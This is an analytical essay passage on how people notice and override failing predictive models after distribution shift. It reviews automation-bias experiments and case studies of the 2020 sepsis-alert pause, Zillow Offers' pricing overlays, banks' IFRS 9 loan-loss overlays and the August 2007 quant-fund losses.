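Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, showed people cases unlike a model's training data in three prediction tasks. Two of the tasks were to predict whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release and whether they would reoffend within two years. The models for these tasks were trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, so younger defendants were unfamiliar to them. In the third task, the model had to identify a person's profession from a short online biography, and biographies under 281 characters were unfamiliar.

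For each task, 1,296 crowdworkers judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Some saw the model's predictions and others worked alone. The table compares the accuracy of people working alone with that of the models alone.

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
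| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

In all three tasks, people who had the model's help did worse than the model alone on familiar cases. On unfamiliar defendants they did about as well as the model, and none of their small gains over it was statistically significant. The gap closed in large part because the model got worse. In the first task, its accuracy fell by 13 percentage points, while that of unaided people fell by five.

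Participants in the first task also agreed with the model about 10 points less often on unfamiliar defendants. Liu and colleagues suggest that people seemed to recognise that the model was more likely to be wrong there. But participants who never saw the model's predictions also matched them less often on these cases, so the drop may only mean that people's own judgements of young defendants differ more from the model's predictions.

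A better test is whether people agreed with the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong. On unfamiliar defendants, only two of the six groups who saw predictions did so to a statistically significant degree, compared with five of the six groups who did not see them. Participants who saw predictions agreed with wrong ones more often than those who worked without them, so showing people the predictions appears to have drawn them towards the model's mistakes as well.

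In *You'd Better Stop!*, an experiment on covariate shift, Chiang and Yin (2021) found that people relied on the model more for unfamiliar data than for familiar data, although it performed worse on the unfamiliar data. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) calls this result surprising and lists the experiment, with the work of Liu and colleagues, among the few studies of the question. Chiang and Yin also found that making people aware of the model's possible weakness on such data reduced their excess reliance, but letting them visualise the data and the model's performance did not seem to help.

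The biography task suggests why reliance can rise. Participants agreed with the model slightly more often on short biographies than on long ones, and Liu and colleagues think this was because the short texts gave participants too little information to form a confident opinion. Reliance on a model depends on people's confidence in themselves as well as in the model. An unprecedented shock can undermine both, and someone who has no idea what to expect may prefer a definite forecast of 4% to no forecast at all.

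These were short experiments with laypeople and simple models, and Liu and colleagues chose the age and length limits to make the models' accuracy fall as much as possible. A typical session lasted under ten minutes, so nobody had time to grow complacent, and conditions did not change partway through. The experiments test whether people can tell when a model faces cases it handles badly, but not whether they would notice after years of watching it work.

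### Whether explanations expose a faulty model

Seeing how a model reaches its predictions does not always help people notice when its reasoning no longer fits. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who saw the model's formula, including the weight of each input, were less able to correct its large mistakes than those who saw only its predictions, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them.

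*Misplaced Trust* (2020) describes work by Lai and Tan in which people agreed with recommendations more often when they received more information about them, even if the information was fake. More detailed explanations also increased physicians' trust in a system for clinical decisions. The presence of an explanation seems to reassure people, regardless of its content.

Liu and colleagues tested interactive explanations. In the defendant tasks, for example, participants could move a slider to change the defendant's age and see whether the prediction changed. The interactive explanations did not improve the accuracy of people's decisions compared with ordinary highlighting of the important inputs, or make people less likely to follow wrong predictions. Participants in both defendant tasks still rated the interactive explanations as more useful.

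In an earlier pilot study, participants challenged the model when an explanation contradicted their intuition, but their intuition was not always better. One participant asked why a charge of violence made the model less likely to predict that a defendant would break the terms of release. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may be more careful because the consequences are so severe. After a real shift, an operator would have the same difficulty telling a counterintuitive pattern that still holds from one that no longer does.

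Doctors and nurses did not do much better than crowdworkers, despite having more relevant knowledge. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without a model, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time, and a sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Models that the team had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in every patient aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

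Some clinicians also saw a heat map marking the areas of the X-ray behind the prediction, which gave them a chance to notice that the model had relied on irrelevant parts of the image. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference from the 11.3-point drop without a heat map could easily be due to chance. Classifying every elderly patient as having pneumonia is a crude fault, and these clinicians had the patient's history.

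These clinicians' experience contrasts with that of the hotline workers in Allegheny County, who also had independent information and used it. One difference is that the hotline workers handled such reports every day and had previously done so without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the tool's display, which showed only a number, may also have mattered. If it had also shown the tool's inputs, workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records.

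### Telling people that the data have shifted

A system can warn people that a case is unlike the model's training data, instead of explaining the model. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, built such a warning for three models that looked for disease in skin photographs, lung recordings, and movement data. The skin model needed one because it classified every picture of a human face as a vascular lesion.

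Park and colleagues converted the output of a shift detector into a confidence score from 0 to 100, with low scores for inputs unlike the training data. They showed 192 members of the public 24 imaginary test results, half of them with the score. All participants learned that the model was 90% accurate. Participants trusted results with a high score more than the same kind of result without one, and results with a low score less. The effect was 0.39 on trust and 0.18 on willingness to make a medical decision, on a scale where 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large.

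Participants also learned something about which inputs the model could handle. After the scenarios, they were moderately good at picking out new examples that would get a high score, doing best with photographs and worst with movement data. This is encouraging because a person who knows what a model can't handle doesn't depend on the detector.

The warnings depend on detectors that almost always recognised wholly irrelevant inputs, such as faces, but were often poor at recognising medical data from a different source. On a separate set of lung recordings, the lung model's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 2.1%. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar recordings, the two better detectors flagged only 42% and 46% of the new ones. Any input within this threshold received a confidence score of at least 90, so more than half of the new recordings would have scored 90 or higher even though the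 model was almost always wrong about them.

High scores also influenced people more than low ones did (0.48 compared with 0.32 for trust). A detector that misses a shift may therefore leave people worse off than no detector, because its high scores would falsely reassure them. In a pure concept shift such as the layoffs, every application would look familiar and score highly. The study could not measure this harm because its scenarios were hypothetical and participants had nothing at stake.

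### How well people and models do together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people working with a model to each working alone. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks.

The average combines two opposite results. Adding a person to the model gave better results than either alone when people were more accurate than the model, but worse results than the model alone when the model was more accurate. A person who knows a subject well enough to outperform the model is presumably also better at judging when to rely on it. If a shock makes a model that was more accurate than its operator less accurate, the two together could then do better than either alone. But the operator would have to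 notice the change, and the experiments mostly compare different tasks and people, not the same people before and after a change.

More recent work suggests that what people learn about combining their judgement with a model's on one subject may not carry over to another. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) combines human forecasts and model forecasts with the formula

estimate = β₀ + β₁ × (human forecast) + β₂ × (model forecast).

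The formula's weights for human and model forecasts are fitted on all topics except one, which serves as the test. On ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions, the formula did better when tested on questions about closing prices than on the topics used to fit it. On TESS, a set of social-science experiments, its error rose sharply when the test topic was the credibility of sexual misconduct claims. The failures sometimes coincided with a large change in how closely human and model forecasts moved together, but they were hard to anticipate. If fitted weights don't reliably work on a new topic, an underwriter's sense of how far to trust the model probably doesn't either.

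A language model's mistakes can also be hard to notice when they are fluently written. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people supervised language-model agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights and making card payments. The agents first wrote a plan, which some participants could edit, and then carried it out step by step. Participants readily put too much trust in plans that looked plausible. The agents' environment did not change during the experiment, so the study tests attention to errors in general rather than to errors caused by a shift.

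### What makes a failure easier to notice

Independent information has the strongest support from practice, based on the Allegheny County case. The information must be able to differ from the model's inputs when those inputs are wrong. An underwriter who reads only the application form that the model used has no independent information, but a phone call to the applicant's employer could reveal the layoffs within minutes. The clinicians' poor results show that having such information does not guarantee that operators will notice a failure, and the habit of using it may depend on having done the job without a model.

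Feedback helps operators notice a failure if it arrives soon enough, as it did for Instacart's engineers in 2020, and if they can connect it to the right model. The lender could show underwriters missed first instalments by the month each loan was made and the model version that approved it, so that they don't blame the new model for defaults on loans the old one approved.

Having more time also helps, but less. The studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance, and the hotline workers had time to open the records. But the participants in Liu and colleagues' study had no time limit and still followed many wrong predictions. Having to answer for one's decisions also reduced automation bias in earlier research, which may matter for judges and other officials whose work the public can see.

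People also need a reason to spend that time doubting the model. Chiang and Yin's participants relied on it less once they knew that it might do badly on the new data, and Park and colleagues' participants responded to a score on the individual case. A manager can give people a reason without any detector. When layoffs are in the news, for instance, the manager can tell underwriters that day which employers are involved and ask them to check applicants who work there first. The warning would reach them about a year before the first affected loan was recorded as a default. This would work only for shocks that somebody has already recognised, and each false warning would make underwriters more likely to ignore the next.

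## Overriding a whole system: four cases

Overlays and decisions to stop a system are harder to study than single overrides. Organisations rarely keep an untouched copy of the system running for comparison, so the evidence comes from individual events. In spring 2020, an American hospital paused a model that warned staff about sepsis. In 2021, managers at the property company Zillow allegedly raised their algorithm's offers for houses. Banks adjusted their forecasts of loan losses from 2020 onwards, and in August 2007 hedge funds sold shares that their models had selected.

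### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. When a score reaches the hospital's threshold, staff receive an alert.

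The pandemic changed the mix of patients within weeks, as hospitals cancelled planned operations and admitted people with COVID-19. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that the model was producing too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' impression against the model's scores in four health systems, including Michigan's. They applied one threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day, so their counts may differ from the number of alerts nurses saw at a particular hospital.

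| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%, so the nurses were right about the volume. The change would also have been easy to detect without them, because the share of patients with an alert had stayed at 9% or 10% for the previous eight weeks. A daily count would have shown the rise by the second week after the first case.

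Emptier wards can explain less than half of the rise in the share of patients flagged. If the model would not have flagged any of the patients missing from the wards, and no one's score had changed, the original 953 alerts a day would have been spread over 6,634 patients, raising the share from 9% to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, or from higher scores for patients who were no sicker than before.

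The patients were probably sicker. More than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues conclude that cancelled operations and a more seriously ill population can explain the higher share of patients with alerts. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* reports the same pattern at another institution, where surgical records from the first wave show fewer planned operations and higher ASA scores, which anaesthetists use to grade how ill a patient is. By the end of the second wave, the mix of patients had almost returned to normal.

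If the extra alerts correctly identified sicker patients, the change was close to a covariate shift that the model handled well. But COVID-19 can cause fever, rapid breathing and organ damage, which are also signs of bacterial sepsis. If patients with these signs were now less likely to have bacterial sepsis, the change was a concept shift, and many of the extra alerts were false.

The share of flagged patients who really had sepsis would help separate these explanations. Suppose it was 10% before the pandemic, or about 95 of the 953 daily alerts. If the extra alerts were just as accurate, the share would stay at 10%, or about 136 of the 1,363. If all the extra alerts were false, it would fall to 7%. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so the real figures are unknown.

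Even with the patients' records, the comparison would be difficult. Researchers often identify sepsis by worsening organ function combined with a doctor's decision to order a culture and give antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) used a definition of this kind. If doctors gave antibiotics to COVID-19 patients as a precaution, some of those patients would count as sepsis cases for that reason, so the pandemic could change how sepsis was labeled as well as the patients themselves.

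The model may not have worked well before the pandemic either, which would weaken the claim that the pandemic broke it. The 2026 validation included the original model, run at four health systems between 2023 and 2025, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 7–14% of flagged patients had sepsis. If the model was about as accurate in early 2020, nurses were already dealing with many false alerts when the number of alerts rose.

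Pausing the alerts could have been right even if the model was as accurate as ever. A correct alert helps only when it leads staff to treat a patient sooner, and in 2021 Wong and colleagues noted that no one had shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improve patients' outcomes. Responding to alerts also takes time, and staff had little of it that April. Many hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, and those responses might not suit a patient with COVID-19. Even without knowing why the alerts had increased, the nurses could tell that there were too many to deal with.

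The pause's effect on patients is unknown. The study reports how many alerts the model generated, but not whether Michigan's staff treated sepsis later during the pause, or what they did with the time they saved. Michigan later resumed live alerts from the original model, before installing a new version in November 2024. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

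Epic released the new version in 2022. In the 2026 validation, it outperformed the original at all four health systems, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, after each system had adjusted it to its own past patients. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis. But its measured accuracy depends on whether one counts patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score and 0.62 using every score. A hospital that checks only the first figure may therefore not understand why its nurses complain.

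Later accounts of the pause claim more than the evidence supports. The review *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* says hospitals had to deactivate a widely used sepsis system during the pandemic "because it could not adapt to changing patient demographics". The alert counts for Epic's model show that it created more work for nurses when they had less capacity for it. If the review is referring to that model, the counts cannot establish the explanation it gives.

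### Zillow Offers in 2021

In 2018 Zillow, best known for its property websites, began to buy homes directly from owners, renovate them and resell them. It closed this business, Zillow Offers, in November 2021 after heavy losses. The usual explanation is that the pandemic made house prices unpredictable and the pricing algorithm failed. "COVID broke our models," the housing economist Ali Wolf told the trade magazine Builder (*Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*). Investors who sued the company alleged instead that managers had been raising the algorithm's offers for months to buy more homes.

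*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) sets out the investors' allegations, which no court has tried. Zillow's pricing process originally began with the Zestimate, its automated estimate of a home's current value. A pricing expert adjusted this figure, and other models predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. From February 2021, Zillow used the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets, without the expert's adjustment.

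Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, had set a goal of buying and selling 5,000 homes a month within five years. In early 2021 the company was well short of that pace and behind its competitors. According to the investors, its models were underestimating how fast prices were rising, which made its offers too low to attract enough sellers. Managers responded with a programme called Project Ketchup. Between about June and August 2021, they allegedly added systematic overlays that raised offers by an average of 4–8% across all markets. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington draws on the same part of the complaint but puts the increase at up to 7%.

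Zillow's purchases rose from an average of 1,823 homes a quarter in the two quarters before the overlays to 7,359 a quarter in the three quarters after they began. To offset the higher prices, it allegedly reduced the scope of renovations and what it paid for them. Some contractors then refused the work, and unrenovated homes piled up. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

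Zillow disputes this account. It told the district court that applying overlays to the algorithm's prices was not really different from adjusting the algorithm. Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, describes the manual adjustments as a way to improve the algorithm's accuracy. Zillow also argued that nothing showed its high offers had created demand rather than responded to it in a competitive market. On this view, the overlays were an ordinary correction to a model that lagged behind a rising market, and the business closed because nobody could forecast prices well enough.

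Zillow's profits give some support to its account. Its chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, told an investment conference in September 2021 that the company aimed to come within 2 percentage points of breaking even on each home. In the second quarter it had earned 5.76%, partly because prices had risen while it owned the homes. If prices kept rising at the same pace, offers 4 points higher would have brought the margin down to about 1.8%, inside the target range. A manager could therefore have wanted to raise offers without meaning to overpay.

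But an overlay of 8 points would have turned the margin into a loss of more than 2%. Even the smaller overlay depended on a forecast of future prices, which were difficult for Zillow's models to predict. The spring profits showed that prices had been rising, but not that they would keep rising through the months Zillow needed to renovate and resell a home.

Raising offers also changes which homes a company buys. Suppose that 100 homes are worth $400,000 each, and the algorithm offers $380,000 for half of them and $420,000 for the other half, so its average offer is right. If sellers know what their homes are worth, they accept only the high offers, and the company buys 50 homes and overpays by $20,000 on each, or $1 million in total.

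A 7% overlay raises the offers to $406,600 and $449,400. All the sellers now accept, so the company buys twice as many homes and overpays by an average of $28,000 per home, or $2.8 million per 100 offers. If prices rise by 7% before resale, it gets its money back and the overlay looks like good judgement. If prices stay level, it loses almost three times as much as it would have without the overlay. Real sellers also pay for speed and convenience, so Zillow's losses would not follow this pattern exactly. But the example shows why buying more homes was not evidence that the offers had become more accurate.

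To divide the blame for a loss between the algorithm and the overlay, let B be the price Zillow paid for a home, M the price the algorithm and analysts had set before the overlay, and S the amount the home later brought in after costs. The loss is

B − S = (B − M) + (M − S).

The first term is the overlay, and the second is the error in the original price, which could be positive or negative. The published accounts give only rough totals for the left-hand side. Separating the terms would require knowing M for each home.

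Based on Zillow's published figures, overlays of the alleged size could have mattered. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Divided by the 9,680 homes it bought that quarter, the write-down is about $31,000 per home. Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, and a 7% overlay on that price would be $28,000.

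The similarity of these amounts does not prove that the overlays caused the loss. Zillow had already sold some of the homes, and the write-down reflects estimates of future prices and costs. The original offers may also have been too low when Zillow made them, in which case part of the overlay corrected an error. Zillow would also have bought fewer homes with lower offers, so its total loss would probably have been smaller even if the algorithm had been just as inaccurate.

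Investors learned of the trouble in stages. On 18 October 2021, Zillow confirmed that it would buy no more homes that year and blamed a renovation backlog. On 31 October, analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets reported that Zillow had listed many homes for less than it had paid. Two days later, the company announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut a quarter of its workforce. Barton said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

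The backlog and the forecasting problem made each other worse. Zillow wrote in a letter to shareholders, quoted by WRAL TechWire, that it had wanted to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". A market maker earns a small profit on each transaction and tries not to depend on which way prices move. A home that sits unrenovated for an extra three months exposes its owner to three more months of price changes and requires a longer forecast than the offer was based on.

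Stopping did not end the losses, because Zillow had already agreed to buy more homes. It held about 9,800 and had another 8,200 under contract, according to RISMedia (2021), citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The company expected to lose a further $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Including the previous quarter's $304 million, the expected total was as much as $569 million.

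The lawsuit concerned whether Zillow had misled shareholders by crediting better pricing models for the increase in purchases. It never established which account was right. When the district court allowed most of the case to proceed in 2022, it had to assume by law that the investors' factual allegations were true. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision to let the investors sue as a group. The judges noted that Zillow had praised its progress on pricing and then, a few months later, described the algorithm's error rate as "far more volatile" than expected. They did not decide whether Zillow had committed fraud or what had caused its losses.

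On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal (KSL). On 28 October, Zillow announced that it would pay $212.5 million to settle the case, with insurance covering about $48 million (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The company did not admit wrongdoing, and a judge still had to approve the agreement. The size of the settlement suggests that Zillow saw a serious risk in going to trial, but a company may settle to avoid that risk even if it expects to win.

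It is therefore unclear whether the algorithm would have done better alone. Zillow used the overlays and bought homes at prices it later regretted. Without them, it might have bought fewer homes and lost less, or competitors might have outbid it for the good homes and left it with those its algorithm had overvalued. The failure is not a clear example of people trusting an algorithm too much, since by the company's own account people were adjusting it.

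### Bank loan-loss models from 2020

At Zillow, the case for an overlay rested on a forecast of house prices. Banks adjusted their models in 2020 because of facts that everyone could see. Under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard in force since 2018, banks must set money aside for loan losses before borrowers default. For each loan, a model estimates

expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost × amount owed.

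For most loans, the estimate covers defaults in the next twelve months. Once a loan's risk has risen significantly, it must cover the loan's remaining life. A worse economic forecast can therefore raise the provision in two ways, by increasing the estimated risk of default and by moving loans to the lifetime estimate. Suppose a borrower owes 10,000 for five years, has a 2% chance of default each year, and would cost the bank half the debt by defaulting. The twelve-month expected loss is 100. If the annual risk doubles to 4% and the bank switches to a lifetime estimate, the expected loss rises about ninefold to 920, ignoring repayments and interest.

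Models of this kind learned from earlier recessions, when defaults rose as output fell and unemployment increased. In 2020 British output fell by about a tenth, far more than in any recession in the banks' usable records. But the government paid the wages of millions of people who could not work, and lenders let customers postpone payments. A given fall in output now led to fewer defaults than before, which is a concept shift. Managers knew about the support schemes, which the models did not include.

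The problem was obvious without a statistical alarm. In March 2020 the International Accounting Standards Board, which wrote IFRS 9, told companies not to apply their existing methods mechanically, and to consider an overlay if a model could not reflect the effects of the pandemic or of government support. Bank supervisors in Britain and the euro area gave similar advice, partly because they feared that banks would stop lending if provisions rose too far.

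Banks adjusted their models' estimates in both directions. Early in the pandemic, a bank could reduce the losses its model predicted to allow for the support. When output recovered, models could predict an equally implausible fall in defaults, even though the support had only postponed some defaults. Banks then used overlays to keep provisions above the models' estimates. Lloyds, for example, held a general overlay of £400 million for the risk that its economic forecasts were too optimistic.

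Overlays are hard to add up across banks. One bank may change the unemployment forecast that goes into its model, while another leaves the forecast alone and adds an amount to the model's result. The provisions could be identical, but only the second bank would necessarily report an overlay. A manager can also count the same bad news twice by adding an overlay for unemployment when the model already includes a higher unemployment rate.

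Much of the expected loss did not occur in the following year. Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest together charged about £12 billion against their profits for bad loans in 2020. In 2021 they released about £3 billion because they expected smaller losses. The banks' total forecasts in 2020 had therefore been too pessimistic, but we can't tell from these amounts how accurate the overlays were, because they combine the models' estimates, the overlays and actual defaults.

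An overlay that proved too cautious was not necessarily a mistake. Suppose the invented lender's managers think that salaried borrowers will default at 4% if the government supports wages and at 14% if it doesn't. If they consider the two equally likely, they should expect a rate of 9%. On 800 loans with a loss of 9 per default, the model's 4% implies a provision of 288, and an overlay of 360 raises it to 648. If wage support continues, the lender can release the 360. If support ends, losses reach 1,008 and the provision falls 360 short. The overlay is wrong in both cases, though it was the best average estimate when the managers made it.

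Judging the banks' overlays properly would require knowing how likely governments were to end support early and how many borrowers would then have defaulted. The support continued, so nobody observed the alternative. A single recession is also only one test of each bank's judgement, even if the bank has millions of borrowers, because those borrowers all depended on the same government decisions.

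Some overlays outlasted the shock that prompted them. Banks kept part of their pandemic provisions as new worries about energy prices, inflation and war appeared. In *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024), the European Central Bank warned against broad overlays that banks had not tied to a particular risk or group of borrowers. Such an overlay is hard to test because there is no specific set of defaults to compare it with. It also gives managers a reserve that they can release in a year of low profits.

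### Quantitative equity funds in August 2007

Managers of some hedge funds had only a few days in August 2007 to decide whether to override their models, while a bank can take months to decide whether an overlay is still necessary. The funds' models chose large numbers of shares to buy and others to *sell short*, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The two halves roughly balanced, so a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on the funds. In the week of 6 August, many of these funds had losses far outside their past experience, although the overall market moved much less.

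Hedge funds do not publish their positions, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated a simple strategy of the same general type in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). The strategy bets that yesterday's price movements will partly reverse. Its position in share i is proportional to

−(r_i − r_m),

where r_i is the share's return on the previous day and r_m is the average return of all the shares. It buys shares that did worse than average and sells short those that did better.

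The simulated strategy lost about 1.2% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.8% on Wednesday and 2.9% on Thursday, then gained 5.9% on Friday. These movements were dangerous because funds traded largely with borrowed money. A fund with $4 of purchased shares and $4 of short positions for every dollar of its own capital would have lost or gained four times these percentages. The table shows the results of three possible decisions on Thursday evening for such a fund, starting with capital of 100.

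| | Keep all positions | Sell half on Thursday evening | Sell everything on Thursday evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday evening | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Thursday evening | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Friday evening | 93 | 84 | 75 |

A manager who sold everything would have been left with a 25% loss, while one who did nothing would have recovered most of it the next day. This calculation ignores trading costs and assumes the fund could sell at Thursday's closing prices. A large fund selling in a hurry would have received worse prices and lost more than 25%.

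According to Khandani and Lo, the losses began when at least one large fund or bank trading desk sold its positions quickly, perhaps because it had lost money elsewhere and needed cash. Other funds had built similar models and held many of the same shares. The sales lowered the prices of shares these funds owned, and purchases to close the short positions raised the prices of shares they had bet against. The resulting losses forced these funds to sell as well, which moved prices further in the same direction.

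Borrowing made this hard to avoid. A fund with capital of 100 and positions of 800 has a ratio of 8 to 1. If it loses 25, its capital falls to 75 while its positions, counting both halves, are still worth about 800, so the ratio rises to almost 11 to 1. To return to 8 to 1, the fund has to cut its positions to 600. Its lenders or its own risk rules may require this, whatever its managers think of the model. When such a fund overrode its model, it was partly following a rule written in calmer times.

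On this explanation, the models could still pick shares well, but forced trading had temporarily distorted prices, which moved back once the pressure eased. A fund that sold made its own temporary loss permanent and deepened the losses of funds that held on.

Managers could not be sure of this on Thursday evening. They could see their losses almost immediately, without the label delay that a lender faces, but a lasting change in how share prices behaved could also have caused those losses. Managers could have distinguished the two explanations if they had known that other funds were being forced to sell, but those funds had strong reasons to keep it secret. A manager might have suspected forced selling on seeing unrelated shares in the portfolio move against the fund together.

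The decision to hold depended on how likely the manager thought a rebound was. Suppose Friday would bring either the leveraged fund's actual gain of 24% or another loss like Thursday's, about 11%. Holding then has a positive expected return if the chance of a rebound is more than about one in three (11/35). But a fund close to its lenders' limit cannot decide on expected return alone, because another 11% loss would reduce its capital from 75 to about 66, and the lenders might then close its positions before any rebound.

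On 13 August, Goldman Sachs announced that it and outside investors would put $3 billion into one of its quantitative funds, Global Equity Opportunities, which had lost roughly 30% of its value. The new money let the fund wait and keep positions it might otherwise have had to sell. Most managers did not have a parent company that could provide such support.

The forced-selling account is still an inference. Khandani and Lo did not see which fund sold first, and their simulated strategy was much simpler than those of real funds. In a 2011 follow-up, they simulated portfolios based on five common ways of choosing shares and examined records of individual trades. They found signs that funds had begun to reduce similar positions in July, and that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell had withdrawn starting on 8 August. These findings support the main explanation but suggest that the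 shock was less sudden than it first appeared. It is also impossible to say how far prices would have fallen if more or fewer funds had kept their positions.

### Knowledge, incentives and reversibility

The four overrides differ in what people knew, what they stood to gain, and how easily they could undo the decision. The entry on Zillow's incentives relies on the investors' allegations, which have not been tested at trial.

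| Case | What people knew that the model did not use | Pressure on the decision | What they could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts | Nurses could not keep up with the alerts | Scarce staff time | The hospital could restart the alerts, but not go back and treat a patient sooner |
| Zillow Offers | Purchases were below target and recent profits above it | A goal of buying many more homes | Managers could lower the next offer, but not return homes already bought |
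| Loan-loss overlays | Governments were paying wages and banks were postponing payments | Supervisors' advice and the effect on reported profit | Banks could release the provision later |
| Quantitative funds | The size of their own losses, and perhaps rumours of forced selling | Lenders' demands and risk limits | Funds could buy the shares back, but at the new price |

The banks came closest to a broken-leg case, although knowing about wage support did not tell them how many borrowers would default. The nurses' information was narrower but more relevant to their decision. They knew little about whether the model could still recognise sepsis, but a great deal about whether staff could respond to its alerts, which have no value if nobody can respond.

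Zillow's managers knew that they were buying fewer homes than the company wanted. That could justify paying more to gain market share, if the company was willing to bear the cost, but it was not evidence that the homes were worth more. Managers who use an overlay to correct a pricing error should reduce it when the error changes direction, whereas managers who use one to meet a purchasing target have a reason to keep it until the company reaches the target. A record of when managers reduced their overlays could therefore help distinguish Zillow's account from the investors'.

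An incentive does not prove that a decision was wrong. Nurses benefit from fewer interruptions, but they also see what happens to patients whose sepsis goes untreated. The fund managers' incentives could conflict with their judgement, since a manager who believed that prices would rebound might still have to sell. Observers who see only the sale cannot tell whether the manager had stopped trusting the model or had to sell because lenders had lost confidence in the manager.

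A person can be less sure about an override if it is easy to reverse, but this gives little protection when thousands of binding decisions can follow before the first result arrives. If the nurses had been wrong about the alerts, the hospital could have restarted them the same day, and the harm would have been limited to the patients affected in the meantime. Zillow could also have withdrawn its overlays within a day, but it would not have known that it should. Zillow learned what a home was worth only when it tried to sell the home, and by the third quarter it was buying more than 100 homes a day.

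## Arrangements and rules that make an override work

An organisation has more time to think before a shock than during one, so it can settle most of its override procedure in advance. The procedure needs a trigger, a person with the authority to act, a fallback to replace the model, enough capacity to run the fallback, and a rule for switching back. If one of these is missing, the others may be useless. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo had a trigger and trained staff, but requests came in faster than the staff could answer them.

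### A trigger, and someone who may act on it

A *trigger* is an observation that the organisation has agreed in advance to act on. Staff can test a proposed trigger on old records and count the false alarms it would have raised. An agreed trigger also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome signal or overreact to news.

A response that takes little effort and does little harm can have a sensitive trigger, but a more disruptive one needs a stricter trigger. The invented lender should refuse all salaried applicants only if it is more than 60% sure that mass layoffs have happened. It could easily phone a few employers whenever a large employer announces job cuts, and stop lending to salaried applicants only if the calls confirm layoffs at several firms. Repayments arrive too late to be the main trigger, but the lender knows the number of overrides the same day. If underwriters normally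 overrule 50 approvals a month and suddenly overrule 120, they have probably noticed something, although they may all be reacting to the same newspaper article.

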